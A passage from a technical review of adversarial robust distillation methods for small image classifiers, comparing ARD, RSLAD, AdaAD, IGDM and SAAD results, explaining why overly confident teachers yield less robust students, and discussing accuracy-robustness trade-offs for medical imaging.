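In ARD, the attack and the loss have different targets. If the teacher misclassifies an image, an attack that pushes the student away from the true label may push it towards the teacher's answer, which makes the training example easier instead of harder.

Zi and colleagues removed the true label from both parts in Robust Soft Label Adversarial Distillation (RSLAD). The attack now looks for the perturbation that moves the student furthest from the teacher's clean-image output:

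$$\delta = \arg\max_{\|\delta\|_\infty \le \epsilon} \mathrm{KL}\left(T(x) \,\|\, S(x+\delta)\right)$$

In the earlier cat example, one perturbation moved the student towards "dog" and another towards "frog", the class to which the teacher assigns the lowest probability. Both gave the same true-label loss, so ARD's attack ranks them equally. The "frog" perturbation gave a higher KL divergence, so RSLAD's attack ranks it higher.

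RSLAD improves robust accuracy over ARD by about two points. Zi and colleagues used a TRADES-trained WideResNet-34-10 teacher with 53.1% robust accuracy. A ResNet-18 student reached 51.5% with RSLAD and 49.2% with ARD, and a MobileNetV2 student reached 50.2% with RSLAD and 48.3% with ARD. Clean accuracy changed by about half a point or less.

Some of this gain comes from longer training, because RSLAD made 300 passes through the data and ARD made 200. Zi and colleagues also swapped the two parts separately for the ResNet-18 student:

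| Attack | Loss | Passes | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | ARD | 200 | 49.2% |
| ARD | ARD | 300 | 49.7% |
| RSLAD | ARD | 300 | 50.4% |
| ARD | RSLAD | 300 | 49.9% |
| RSLAD | RSLAD | 300 | 51.5% |

For the same training length, the new attack adds 0.7 points, the new loss adds 0.2, and the two together add 1.8. The attack and the loss seem to work best when they share a target, though differences this small could be partly due to chance.

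Soft labels alone do not explain the result. When Zi and colleagues replaced the teacher's output with label smoothing, which spreads a little of the true class's probability evenly over the other classes, robust accuracy was 47.9%. When they used soft labels from a naturally trained teacher, it was 42.9%.

### Relying less on the teacher where it fails

As the student becomes more robust, its adversarial examples get harder and the teacher misclassifies them more often. *Reliable Adversarial Distillation with Unreliable Teachers* (Zhu, Yao and colleagues, 2021) proposed Introspective Adversarial Distillation (IAD) to address this. The student relies fully on the teacher when the teacher classifies both the clean and the attacked image correctly, partly when it gets only the clean one right, and not at all when it gets both wrong. In the last two cases, the student makes up the difference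 with its own output on the clean image.

The version built on ARD keeps ARD's attack and adds a term to the loss:

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(T(x) \,\|\, S(x+\delta)\right) + \gamma\,\mathrm{KL}\left(S(x) \,\|\, S(x+\delta)\right), \qquad \gamma = 1 - T_y(x+\delta)^{\beta}$$

$T_y(x+\delta)$ is the probability that the teacher gives the true class on the attacked image. The weight $\gamma$ is zero for the first 60 of 200 passes because the student's own outputs are not yet worth copying. After that, the correction is mild at the chosen $\beta = 0.1$. The weight is 0.07 when the teacher gives the true class a probability of 50%, 0.21 at 10%, and only 0.37 at 1%.

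This formula does not fully implement the plan, because the teacher's term keeps its full weight even when the teacher misclassifies the clean image. The argument for distrusting the teacher is also weaker for ARD than it seems, because ARD trains the student to match the teacher's output on the clean image, which the attack cannot change.

IAD's measured gain over ARD is small. With an adversarially trained ResNet-18 as the teacher and another ResNet-18 as the student, robust accuracy rose from 48.1% with ARD to 48.7% with IAD, while clean accuracy fell from 83.1% to 82.1%. Zi and colleagues reran IAD with their larger WideResNet teacher and found no real difference from ARD (49.1% against 49.2% for ResNet-18, and 48.4% against 48.3% for MobileNetV2). However, their formula for IAD also scales down the teacher's term, so they may have tested a slightly different loss.

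### Running the teacher inside the attack

RSLAD trains the student towards the same target for every point near the image. But a perturbation can make a cat look slightly more like a dog, and a robust teacher's probability for "dog" might reasonably rise from 0.25 to 0.40. Adaptive Adversarial Distillation (AdaAD), which Huang and colleagues introduced in 2023, runs the teacher on the attacked image too. The attack searches within the perturbation budget for the point where the two networks disagree most, and the student learns to match the teacher there.

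Goldblum and colleagues had tried giving the teacher the attacked image in ARD, but this made the student worse. Using the attacked image this way seems to need a matching attack. *Indirect Gradient Matching for Adversarial Robust Distillation* (Lee, Cho and Kim, 2023) kept AdaAD's loss but replaced its attack with ordinary PGD on the student. The robust accuracy of a ResNet-18 student with a WideResNet-28-10 teacher fell from 28.1% to 25.6% on CIFAR-100.

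The drawback is cost. The teacher's output now changes at every attack step, so each of the ten steps needs a gradient through the large network as well as the small one. Nobody can save the teacher's outputs in advance, as ARD allows. Lee and Chung measured training speed on one graphics card (an NVIDIA A6000), and the hours below follow from their figures:

| Method | Passes per hour | Hours for 200 passes | Peak memory |
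|---|---|---|---|
| ARD | 17.8 | 11 | 4.7 GB |
| IAD | 10.9 | 18 | 4.7 GB |
| RSLAD | 10.9 | 18 | 4.7 GB |
| AdaAD | 1.2 | 163 | 26.8 GB |
| AdaAD with IGDM | 1.2 | 171 | 26.8 GB |
| SAAD | 4.8 | 41 | 26.3 GB |

RSLAD's figure is surprisingly low, since its attack needs no gradients from the teacher. RSLAD would take about 27 hours at its usual 300 passes. AdaAD's extra training time depends on the size of the teacher. With the WideResNet-28-10, Lee and colleagues measured 10.6 minutes per pass for AdaAD and 2.3 minutes when the attack didn't use the teacher.

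SAAD is Lee and Chung's own method, which also gives some training images more weight than others. It is about four times as fast as AdaAD because it computes the teacher's gradient only once per image. Each attack step then estimates the teacher's raw output for the true class, $z_T^y$, along a straight line:

$$z_T^y(x+\delta) \approx z_T^y(x) + \lambda\,\nabla_x z_T^y(x) \cdot \delta$$

Here $\lambda$ sets the size of the correction. The raw outputs for the other classes stay at their clean-image values. This crude estimate is workable because adversarially trained networks are nearly linear over such small distances.

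### What MMARD adds

*MMARD* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents the attack on $\mathrm{KL}(T(x+\delta) \,\|\, S(x+\delta))$ as one of its two contributions, but the attack is the same as AdaAD's, and the paper does not compare its method against AdaAD. The new part is an extra term in the loss.

That term treats the true label, the clean-image output and the attacked-image output as three points in space and measures the angle at the true label:

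$$\psi_T = \frac{(T(x)-y)\cdot(T(x+\delta)-y)}{\|T(x)-y\|_2\,\|T(x+\delta)-y\|_2}$$

The student must match the teacher's value of this cosine. For the cat image, suppose an attack moves the teacher from (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) to (0.40, 0.50, 0.10). The probability lost by "cat" goes to "dog" and "frog" in the same proportions as before, so the cosine is exactly 1. If the attack instead moves the teacher to (0.40, 0.10, 0.50), the cosine is 0.74. The term therefore distinguishes attacks that strengthen the network's existing confusions from attacks that create new ones.

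With the same TRADES teacher as in the RSLAD experiments, MMARD reached 52.5% robust accuracy for ResNet-18 and 51.2% for MobileNetV2, about three points above the published ARD scores. The angle term contributes little of this gain. Removing it lowered the ResNet-18 student's robust accuracy to 52.1%, and doubling its weight lowered the figure to 51.9%. So most of MMARD's gain over RSLAD comes from the part it shares with AdaAD.

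Wang and colleagues also added their attack to older methods, and report that it improved ARD by 0.6 points, to 49.8%. But they trained that student for 300 passes and compared it with one trained for 200. Zi and colleagues had already reached 49.7% with unmodified ARD and 300 passes, so the attack itself added almost nothing. This fits the earlier evidence that changing the attack without also changing the loss helps less.

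### Matching how the teacher's output changes

Like Shao and colleagues, Lee and colleagues train the student to match the teacher's input gradients, but they do so indirectly, with an add-on called the Indirect Gradient Distillation Module (IGDM).

The method relies on a first-order approximation. If a network's raw outputs $f$ are nearly linear around an image, their change between two opposite perturbations depends only on the gradient:

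$$f(x+\delta) - f(x-\delta) \approx 2\,\nabla_x f(x)^\top \delta$$

IGDM compares this change in the two networks and adds the mismatch to another method's loss, $L_{AD}$:

$$L_{AD} + \lambda\, D\left(f_S(x+\delta) - f_S(x-\delta),\; f_T(x+\delta) - f_T(x-\delta)\right)$$

$D$ is a measure of difference, usually the KL divergence. Suppose the teacher's raw output for "cat" falls from 5 at $x-\delta$ to 3 at $x+\delta$, while the student's falls from 6 to 1. The student is too sensitive in the direction of the attack, and the extra term trains it to change by 2 instead of 5. The attack finds a new $\delta$ on every pass, so over time the student is trained to match the teacher's changes in many directions.

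Lee and colleagues tested the linearity assumption on three robust CIFAR-100 teachers. For random noise of up to 8/255, the linear estimate was off by only 1.2% to 1.6% of the output's size. The error grows steadily during ordinary training but stays small during adversarial training.

They also tested simpler alternatives on CIFAR-100, adding each one to ARD with a ResNet-18 student. ARD alone gave 24.8% robust accuracy. Matching the gradients directly gave at most 25.3%, and a large weight on that term sharply reduced clean accuracy. Replacing the teacher's change with zero, which trains the student to keep its output flat around each image, gave at most 26.0% and cut clean accuracy by about nine points. IGDM gave 28.8% with no loss of clean accuracy, so the teacher's slopes seem to carry useful information.

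On CIFAR-10 the gains are smaller. This table uses a public WideResNet-34-10 teacher with 56.9% robust accuracy, and each cell gives clean and robust accuracy:

| Method | ResNet-18 student | MobileNetV2 student |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 85.0% / 49.5% | 84.2% / 48.1% |
| IAD | 84.3% / 50.1% | 83.4% / 48.5% |
| RSLAD | 83.6% / 52.1% | 82.6% / 50.4% |
| AdaAD | 84.7% / 52.8% | 84.2% / 51.4% |
| ARD with IGDM | 85.2% / 50.2% | 84.3% / 49.5% |
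| AdaAD with IGDM | 84.8% / 54.0% | 84.3% / 52.2% |

AdaAD beats RSLAD on both measures here, but not in every setting. For a MobileNetV2 student on CIFAR-100, with a teacher trained by the same recipe, AdaAD reached 25.0%, below both RSLAD (26.9%) and plain ARD (25.3%).

IGDM's most practical result may be the one obtained without using the teacher in the attack. On CIFAR-100 with the WideResNet-28-10 teacher, AdaAD's loss plus IGDM, trained with ordinary PGD on the student, scored 29.3% at 3.4 minutes per pass, while full AdaAD scored 28.1% at 10.6 minutes. Using the teacher in the attack raised IGDM's score by only one point, to 30.3%, and more than tripled the time.

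Lee and colleagues tuned IGDM's weight for each experiment but left the older methods at their published settings. In the two sweeps they show, the weight they chose also had the highest AutoAttack score. This probably overstates IGDM's advantage slightly. But for ARD with IGDM, robust accuracy stayed between 28.4% and 28.8% over most of the range of weights, so tuning cannot explain a four-point gain.

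### Why the scores are hard to compare

Hongsin Lee is the first author of both the IGDM and the SAAD papers, and both papers report results for the public WideResNet-34-10 teacher and a ResNet-18 student. Even so, the robust accuracies differ:

| Method | IGDM paper | SAAD paper |
|---|---|---|
| ARD | 49.5% | 50.8% |
| RSLAD | 52.1% | 52.2% |
| AdaAD | 52.8% | 53.2% |
| AdaAD with IGDM | 54.0% | 53.5% |

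AdaAD with IGDM beats ARD by 4.5 points in one paper and 2.6 in the other. Results for AdaIAD, a variant of AdaAD, also differ between papers. The original AdaAD paper reported 53.0% for AdaIAD and 51.4% for AdaAD, but when Lee and colleagues reran both with the same kind of teacher and student, AdaIAD got 52.3% and AdaAD 52.5%. A published advantage of a point or so is therefore weak evidence that one method is better.

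The choice of teacher matters more than the choice of distillation method. Lee and Chung distilled 15 public teachers into ResNet-18 with RSLAD, and the students' robust accuracy ranged from 41.1% to 52.2%. *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (2026) attributes such differences to how uncertain the teacher is about training images that a small student cannot learn robustly. Maroto and colleagues found that an RSLAD student's robustness also depends on when the teacher's training stopped.

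Papers also differ in which version of the student they test. Robust accuracy often falls late in training, a problem called robust overfitting, so some papers report the best saved version and others the last. In Zi and colleagues' results for ResNet-18, plain adversarial training scored 45.8% at its best and 43.6% at the end, while RSLAD barely changed. RSLAD's advantage is therefore 5.7 points when the best versions are compared and 7.7 when the last ones are. Some of these papers also appear to choose the best version by its score on the test images, which slightly inflates the results.

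Averaging the student's weights over the later passes can have a larger effect than a new loss. In Lee and Chung's experiments, averaging raised ARD's robust accuracy from 40.8% to 46.1% with a teacher that had 63.4% robust accuracy but was a poor match for the student. A paper that uses averaging only for its own method would gain several points from the averaging alone.

Scores also depend on the settings of the test attack. Zi and colleagues ran two versions of 20-step PGD with the same budget but different settings, such as the step size. Their RSLAD ResNet-18 scored 54.2% under one and 55.9% under the other, compared with 51.5% under AutoAttack. Scores labelled "PGD-20" in different papers may therefore not be comparable.

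### The highest scores for small students

Among these methods, AdaAD with IGDM has the highest AutoAttack scores on CIFAR-10, 54.0% for ResNet-18 and 52.2% for MobileNetV2. IGDM first appeared in 2023 and was published at ICLR, a major conference, in 2025. MMARD scores lower, at 52.5% and 51.2%, but it used a weaker teacher, and its ResNet-18 student came within 0.6 points of that teacher.

Small networks can also be made robust without distillation. Lee and Chung's list of public teachers includes two small ones, a ResNet-18 with 55.5% robust accuracy and a close variant with 58.5%. Judging by their names and source papers, both were trained partly on images from generative models, about 100 million in the second case. The distilled students above were trained on only the 50,000 CIFAR-10 training images. Extra data therefore seems to have improved robustness in a network of this size more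 than any of the changes to ARD, but a hospital could use this approach only if it had a generator that produced realistic scans with reliable labels.

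## Why a more robust teacher can produce a less robust student

Some of the most robust public networks make bad teachers. Lee and Chung took the 15 teachers in their RSLAD comparison from RobustBench, a public leaderboard of robust models. The most robust teacher had 73.7% robust accuracy, but its ResNet-18 student had only 44.1%. A teacher with 56.9% robust accuracy produced a student with 52.2%. The most robust teacher's student was even less robust than the same small network trained with TRADES and no teacher, which reached 46.5%.

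As before, robust accuracies are AutoAttack scores on CIFAR-10 at 8/255 unless the text says otherwise.

### Robust saturation

Zi and colleagues noticed a milder version of this in 2021, when they distilled six teachers into a ResNet-18:

| Teacher | Teacher robust accuracy | Student robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| ResNet-18 | 49.2% | 50.8% |
| ResNet-34 | 50.5% | 50.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 50.5% | 50.8% |
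| WideResNet-34-10 | 53.1% | 51.5% |
| WideResNet-34-20 | 56.9% | 50.5% |
| WideResNet-70-16 | 57.2% | 50.3% |

They called the rise and fall "robust saturation" and attributed it to a capacity gap, meaning that a teacher beyond a certain size is too complex for the student to imitate. They recommended a moderately large teacher.

This is weak evidence for a capacity gap. All six students are within 1.2 points of each other, and there is only one result per teacher. Zi and colleagues trained the four smaller teachers with TRADES but took the two largest from another group, so the training recipe changed along with the size.

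Lee and Chung's 15 teachers separate the effects of size and training recipe much better. Four of them are WideResNet-28-10 networks with 36.5 million parameters each, and their students scored from 41.1% to 49.6%. A WideResNet-70-16 with seven times as many parameters produced a better student than any of the four, at 50.9%. Another teacher was a ResNet-18 like its student, so there was no capacity gap, but the student reached only 45.3%, below TRADES.

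A teacher's robustness is also a poor predictor of its student's. Calculated across the 15 teachers in their table, the correlation between teacher and student robust accuracy is about −0.2.

Most papers on new distillation methods never run into this problem, because they use moderately robust teachers. As recently as October 2026, Li and colleagues tested their new method only with WideResNet-34-10 teachers. Their gains may not carry over to stronger teachers.

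### Confident teachers and overfitted students

Lee and Chung compared two teachers that had good students with two that had bad ones. They used PGD to attack each student on training images, then ran the attacked images through its teacher. On most of these images, the teachers with bad students assigned nearly all the probability to the correct class, while the teachers with good students spread it more widely.

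Entropy measures this spread:

$$H(p) = -\sum_i p_i \log p_i$$

For the cat image used earlier, the soft label (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) has an entropy of 0.75. The more confident label (0.98, 0.015, 0.005) has an entropy of 0.11. The maximum entropy is 1.10 for three classes and 2.30 for the ten classes of CIFAR-10.

Confident, correct predictions under attack are desirable in a classifier, but as training targets they are almost the same as hard labels, so the student loses most of the benefit of soft labels.

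The students of confident teachers also showed severe robust overfitting. Lee and Chung measured it as the drop from a student's best PGD-20 accuracy on test images to its accuracy at the end of training:

| Teacher | Teacher robust accuracy | Student robust accuracy | Overfitting (points) | Adversarial variance | Transferable images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WideResNet-34-10 | 56.9% | 52.2% | 0.15 | 0.006 | 98% |
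| WideResNet-70-16 | 64.2% | 50.9% | 0.20 | 0.027 | 68% |
| WideResNet-94-16 | 73.7% | 44.1% | 5.44 | 0.083 | 20% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 63.4% | 41.1% | 7.01 | 0.306 | 15% |

They use adversarial variance to measure how much a student's answers under attack depend on which images it was trained on. They split the training set into random halves, distilled a student on each half, and attacked both students on the same test image. The variance is the average KL divergence of the two outputs from their (normalised) geometric mean. If one student gives "cat" 60% and "dog" 40%, and the other gives 20% and 80%, the variance for that image is about 0.09. The average variance for the most robust teacher is close to this, so its students disagree a lot.

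These four teachers differ in many ways besides confidence, so the table alone can't show that confidence is the cause. For a better test, Lee and Chung used only the WideResNet-70-16 teacher and mixed a growing share of the true label into its outputs, which made them more confident and changed nothing else. The student's variance rose steadily with the share, and students with higher variance overfit more.

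### Transferable adversarial samples

The last column of the table comes from Lee and Chung's own explanation for the failures. They call a training image a transferable adversarial sample if an attack made against the student also disturbs the teacher. The exact test compares three of the teacher's outputs:

$$\mathrm{KL}\left(T(x+\delta_S) \,\|\, T(x)\right) \ge \mathrm{KL}\left(T(x+\delta_S) \,\|\, T(x+\delta_T)\right)$$

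Here $\delta_S$ is the perturbation made against the student and $\delta_T$ is the one made against the teacher. The image passes if the teacher's output under $\delta_S$ is closer to its output under $\delta_T$ than to its output on the clean image.

Suppose the teacher's output is (0.70, 0.25, 0.05) on the clean image and (0.40, 0.50, 0.10) under its own attack. If the student's perturbation moves the teacher's output to (0.50, 0.42, 0.08), the divergence is 0.087 from the clean output and 0.021 from the attacked output, so the image is transferable. If the perturbation moves the output only to (0.68, 0.27, 0.05), the divergences are 0.001 and 0.160, and the image is not transferable.

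The share of transferable images tracks the student's robustness well. Over the 15 teachers, the correlation works out at about 0.9.

Lee and Chung call the shortage of such images a central cause of failure, but there are two reasons to doubt this. First, RSLAD trains the student on the teacher's output for the clean image, so the teacher's response to the attacked image does not affect the loss. Second, the share of such images depends on the student as well as the teacher, since a different distillation method raised it from 20% to 33% with the same teacher.

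Their most direct experiment gave a mixed result. They trained a student normally for 90 passes with the most robust teacher, and then continued with only some of the images:

| Images used after pass 90 | Number | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 50,000 | 84.3% | 44.4% |
| Non-transferable only | 45,161 | 83.9% | 43.1% |
| Transferable only | 4,839 | 80.7% | 44.0% |

Training on only the transferable images, a tenth of the data, made the student almost as robust as training on all of it. But removing the supposedly harmful images did not help.

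### SAAD

Since dropping images didn't work, Lee and Chung reweighted them. Sample-wise Adaptive Adversarial Distillation (SAAD) multiplies each image's loss by the entropy of the teacher's output on the attacked image:

$$L_{SAAD} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} H\left(T(x_i+\delta_i)\right) \cdot L_{AD}(x_i, \delta_i)$$

$L_{AD}$ is the loss of AdaAD with IGDM. Of the two cat labels above, the uncertain one would get about seven times the weight of the confident one.

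SAAD uses entropy as a substitute for transferability because testing transferability exactly requires a separate attack on the large teacher for every image. The substitute is rough, with an AUROC of 0.77 for identifying transferable images. Using the teacher's entropy on clean images instead reduced robust accuracy with the most robust teacher from 50.3% to 48.1%.

SAAD also uses weight averaging, so the last column below gives the older methods the same advantage:

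| ResNet-18 trained with | 73.7% teacher | 63.4% teacher | 63.4% teacher, all with averaging |
|---|---|---|---|
| RSLAD | 44.4% | 40.6% | 46.6% |
| AdaAD with IGDM | 44.9% | 44.8% | 48.2% |
| SAAD | 50.3% | 50.4% | 50.4% |

With the 63.4% teacher, SAAD leads AdaAD with IGDM by 5.6 points, but by only 2.2 points when both use averaging. So more than half of the apparent gain comes from averaging. SAAD also beats TRADES (46.5%) by about four points, but TRADES does not use averaging in that comparison.

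For MobileNetV2, SAAD reached 49.9% with the 73.7% teacher and 48.3% with the 63.4% teacher, compared with 46.5% for TRADES. A variant called SAAD-C adds ordinary distillation on clean images, mainly those on which the teacher is confident. With the 63.4% teacher, it raised the ResNet-18's clean accuracy from 83.7% to 86.4% but lowered its robust accuracy by 0.6 points.

SAAD also had the highest robust accuracy on two harder sets of small photographs. On CIFAR-100 it reached 27.6%, against 24.8% for AdaAD with IGDM. On Tiny-ImageNet, which has 200 classes, the scores were 23.4% and 22.5%. In Lee and Chung's Tiny-ImageNet results, every distilled student beat TRADES (13.3%) by at least four points, which doesn't fit their description of all the teachers in these tests as ineffective.

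Choosing a different teacher helps more than SAAD does. With a WideResNet-34-20 teacher that had 57.7% robust accuracy, plain AdaAD with IGDM produced a student with 52.6% robust accuracy, and SAAD produced one with 52.7%. Both students scored over two percentage points higher than the one SAAD produced with the most robust teacher. SAAD is therefore mainly useful when the teacher is fixed.

### Images a small network cannot learn robustly

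In *Toward Understanding Adversarial Distillation* (ICML 2026), the same two researchers now describe the lack of transferable samples as a symptom. They argue that the underlying cause is a set of training images that a given student cannot learn to classify robustly.

To find these images, they trained 60 models of each architecture, using ten random seeds for each of six training methods: plain adversarial training, TRADES, and ARD with four different teachers. They kept each model's checkpoint with the highest robust test accuracy, before overfitting set in, and attacked every training image with ten steps of PGD. An image counts as robustly unlearnable for an architecture if all 60 models misclassified it under this attack.

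| Architecture | Unlearnable images | Share of the training set |
|---|---|---|
| MobileNetV2 | 8,979 | 18% |
| ResNet-18 | 5,217 | 10% |
| WideResNet-28-10 | 1,697 | 3% |
| WideResNet-34-10 | 1,559 | 3% |

The last figure may be a copying error, because the same number appears for WideResNet-34-10 in the CIFAR-100 results. The trend doesn't depend on it, since the WideResNet-28-10 count is almost as low.

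These are training images, which a large network can classify correctly by memorising them. The lower counts for the WideResNets may therefore partly reflect memorisation instead of better features. Stopping training at the peak reduces this risk but doesn't remove it.

The evidence that unlearnable images cause overfitting is stronger. Lee and Chung shuffled the labels of the 5,217 unlearnable images and trained a ResNet-18 on the full training set with plain adversarial training. The network still eventually reached nearly 100% robust accuracy on the shuffled images, and its robust test accuracy rose and fell just as it did with the correct labels. What the network learns from these images therefore has little to do with what they show. Shuffling the labels of an equal number of learnable images badly damaged test accuracy.

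They also built training sets in which 0% to 20% of the images were unlearnable. As that share grew, robust test accuracy fell for plain adversarial training and for a student with a confident teacher, but it held steady for a student with an uncertain teacher, even at 20%.

Clean accuracy does not reveal this damage. Between the peak and the end of plain adversarial training, about 10% of the test images went from correctly classified to misclassified under PGD. The final network still classified over 95% of those images correctly without the attack.

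### Why confident labels lead to memorised noise

To explain the mechanism, the paper analyses a two-layer network on artificial data with two classes. Each input has several patches, one containing a signal that indicates the correct class and the others containing random noise. In most inputs the signal is a feature $u$ that the student can learn. In a few it is a different feature $v$, and the student's weights are fixed so that they cannot respond to $v$.

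Both kinds of teacher are robust, and both are confident and correct on inputs with $u$. The "good" teacher doesn't use $v$, so it gives each class a probability of exactly 0.5 on the unlearnable inputs. The "bad" teacher uses $v$ and is almost certain of the correct class on those inputs, which makes it the better classifier by ordinary standards.

The distillation loss pushes the student's output for the correct class by the difference between the two networks' probabilities:

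$$\text{push} = p_T - p_S$$

Early in training, the student learns $u$ with either teacher. It soon classifies the learnable inputs confidently, and their push fades. On the unlearnable inputs, the student has no useful signal at first, so its probability is about 0.5. The push from these inputs is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0 with the good teacher, so they barely change the student, but it is about 1 − 0.5 = 0.5 with the bad teacher and stays large for as long as the student's probability stays near 0.5.

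The student cannot reduce this push by using $v$. The rest of the input is noise, so training strengthens the student's response to that particular noise. Because each neuron cubes its input, the response grows faster as it gets larger. Eventually the student gets the training input right by memorising its noise.

The noise is different on a new input, so the memorised response usually does no harm. But an attacker can add the memorised pattern to any input. As in the opening X-ray example, small changes to many values add up, and they can outweigh the signal from $u$. The paper proves that, with high probability, the robust test error goes to zero with the good teacher and is at least about one half with the bad one, no better than guessing.

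It also proves that distillation from a bad teacher follows almost the same course as plain adversarial training, because a label of nearly 1 is nearly a hard label. Lee and Chung's earlier results closely match this prediction. With the 63.4% WideResNet-28-10 teacher, students trained with ARD, IAD and RSLAD reached between 40.6% and 40.8%, compared with 40.9% for plain adversarial training.

### How far the theory applies

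The proof needs conditions that real training does not meet:

- The number of values in a patch must exceed roughly the square of the number of training inputs. CIFAR-10 has 3,072 values per image and 50,000 training images.
- The number of unlearnable inputs can grow only with the logarithm of the patch size, which allows a handful at most. ResNet-18 has over 5,000.
- The bad teacher's raw output must be at least as large as the number of values in a patch, which is far more confident than any real network.
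- Attacks during training may change only the signal patch, while attacks at test time may change everything.
- The test error covers only inputs with the learnable feature.

The paper's simulation suggests that the first condition is stricter than necessary. The students behaved as the theory predicts even with 200 training inputs and 100 values per patch, which is well outside the proven range.

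The theory's explanation of why a teacher becomes confident is less convincing. In the theory, the bad teacher uses a feature that the student's architecture cannot represent, but the ResNet-18 teacher with the 45.3% student had the same architecture as that student. The ICML paper also reports a self-distillation test in which an overfitted ResNet-18 made another ResNet-18 overfit more, while a version saved at its peak reduced overfitting. Neither teacher had more capacity than its student, and the overfitted one had probably become confident by memorising the difficult images, which a teacher cannot do in the theory. The mathematics of the push would still be the same, since it depends only on the teacher's confidence.

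### Choosing a teacher by its entropy

The practical result is a way to compare teachers before distilling from any of them. A good teacher should be uncertain on the images that the student cannot learn. Training 60 models to find those images would be expensive, so the paper uses one:

1. Train the student's architecture with plain adversarial training, and keep the version with the highest robust accuracy on held-out data.
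2. Attack every training image with ten steps of PGD against that network, and collect the images it gets wrong. This is the approximate unlearnable set.
3. Run each candidate teacher on the attacked versions of these images and average the entropy of its outputs.
4. Among teachers that are clearly more robust than the student could become alone, choose the one with the highest average.

The robustness requirement in step 4 matters because a network that gives every class the same probability has the highest possible entropy but teaches the student nothing. The paper's 19 CIFAR-10 teachers all met such a requirement. Among them, the correlation between entropy and student robustness was above 0.9, whether the reference network in step 1 was trained with plain adversarial training or TRADES.

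The pattern also held across five distillation methods. Students averaged 40.7% with a teacher whose entropy was 0.06 and 50.6% with one whose entropy was 1.88. The worst student of the uncertain teacher (48.7%) scored higher than the best student of the confident one (43.9%).

Stopping training early would reduce the robustness lost to a bad choice of teacher. Under PGD-20, the two groups of students were 12.5 points apart at the end of training, but only about 5.8 points apart at their peaks.

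Raising the distillation temperature to soften a confident teacher probably wouldn't help much, because a student that matches the teacher perfectly is still just as confident.

### Medical images

The paper tested the criterion only on natural images, and no test on medical data seems to have been published. A hospital could follow the same steps, which require only the training images, a small network and some candidate teachers. But the entropies above would not work as thresholds, because a classifier with two classes, such as "pneumonia" and "no pneumonia", has a maximum entropy of 0.69.

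The choice of teacher may also matter less at the small perturbation budgets that can fool many medical classifiers. For ResNet-18 on CIFAR-10, the number of unlearnable images fell from 5,217 at 8/255 to 642 at 4/255 and 38 at 2/255. The gap in robust accuracy between the best and worst of four teachers, apparently measured under PGD, fell from 13.6 points to 6.6 and then 2.0. The pattern could differ for medical images, because a faint lesion may be hard to learn robustly even at 2/255.

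The criterion also has a clinical risk that tests on CIFAR-10 cannot show. An uncertain teacher helps by not pushing the student to fit the unlearnable images. If those images were mostly of small or early tumours, the student could have better robust accuracy overall and still miss the cases that matter most. A hospital should check which diagnoses are in the unlearnable set before using the criterion.

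## The accuracy given up for robustness

Robust students make more mistakes on unaltered images than ordinary networks of the same size. The gap is about ten points on CIFAR-10, and Rodriguez and colleagues measured a gap of seven points for an adversarially trained ResNet-50 on chest X-rays. These extra mistakes affect patients even if no one attacks the model.

### Useful patterns that a small change can reverse

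Suppose a disease leaves two signs on a scan. A visible shadow gives the right diagnosis 85% of the time, and a faint texture gives it 95% of the time. The texture brightens thousands of pixels by only 0.005 each, so no radiologist could see it, but a network can detect it by adding up the pixels. An attacker who can change each pixel by up to 0.02 can darken those pixels by four times as much as the disease brightens them, or brighten them on a healthy patient's scan. Adversarial training therefore teaches the network to ignore the texture and use the shadow, which lowers clean accuracy to 85%.

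The texture is a non-robust feature, meaning that it predicts the right class on ordinary images but a small perturbation can make it indicate another class. In *Useful Nonrobust Features Are Ubiquitous in Biomedical Images*, Mouton, Rabe and colleagues (2026) looked for such features in five tasks from MedMNIST, a public collection of small medical images. They shrank the images to 32 by 32 pixels.

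They trained an ordinary network for each task. For every training image it classified correctly, they picked a class at random and ran 100 steps of PGD, with a budget of 4/255, to make the network predict that class. They relabelled the altered image with the random class. To a specialist, the altered images would look like ordinary scans with the wrong labels, so only the non-robust features still matched the labels.

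A second network trained only on these images and then classified unaltered test images. Its balanced accuracy was 59.2% on tissue slides with nine classes, where guessing gives 11%, and 81.6% on pneumonia X-rays, where guessing gives 50%. Balanced accuracy averages the accuracy for each class so that common classes don't dominate. The invisible patterns are therefore evidence about the diagnosis, at least on images like those in the training set.

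Mouton and colleagues also trained robust networks with TRADES at the same budget, and compared them with the ordinary ones on clean images and on MedMNIST-C. This is a set of copies of the test images with added noise, blur, contrast changes, compression and similar damage. The two tasks with the largest reported differences were these:

| Balanced accuracy | Tissue slides | Retinal scans |
|---|---|---|
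| Ordinary network, clean images | 88.6% | 82.9% |
| Robust network, clean images | 76.1% | 72.6% |
| Ordinary network, damaged images | 24.9% | 27.7% |
| Robust network, damaged images | 45.8% | 60.9% |
| Robust network, AutoAttack at 4/255 | 57.5% | 59.0% |

Across the five tasks, robust training lowered accuracy on clean images by 2 to 12 points. Under AutoAttack, the robust networks kept a balanced accuracy of 57% to 74%, while the ordinary ones fell to nearly zero. The overall pattern was the same for AUROC, so the choice of threshold between ill and healthy doesn't explain all of the loss.

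The robust networks also did better on damaged images in every task except pneumonia, where even the network that had learned only non-robust features performed well. A pattern that an attacker can easily reverse may still survive blur and noise, so robustness to one kind of change doesn't guarantee robustness to the other.

### One accurate teacher and one robust teacher

An ordinary network is more accurate on clean images and an adversarially trained one is more accurate on attacked images, so a student could learn from both. Zhao, Yu and colleagues (2022), in *Enhanced Accuracy and Robustness via Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation*, introduced a method of this kind, known as MTARD. Its loss has one term for each teacher:

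$$w_{nat}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(T_{nat}(x) \,\|\, S(x)\right) + w_{adv}\,\mathrm{KL}\left(T_{adv}(x+\delta) \,\|\, S(x+\delta)\right)$$

$T_{nat}$ is the clean teacher, trained in the ordinary way, and $T_{adv}$ is the robust teacher. One teacher can easily dominate if the weights are fixed, so MTARD adjusts the weights $w_{nat}$ and $w_{adv}$ during training to favor the task on which the student is progressing more slowly.

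*Mitigating Accuracy-Robustness Trade-off via Balanced Multi-Teacher Adversarial Distillation* (Zhao, Wang and Wei, 2023) presents B-MTARD, which also balances the teachers' confidence. The method compares the entropy of each teacher's soft labels with that of the student's outputs. It raises a teacher's temperature by 0.001 when the teacher is more confident than the student, and lowers it by the same amount when the teacher is less confident.

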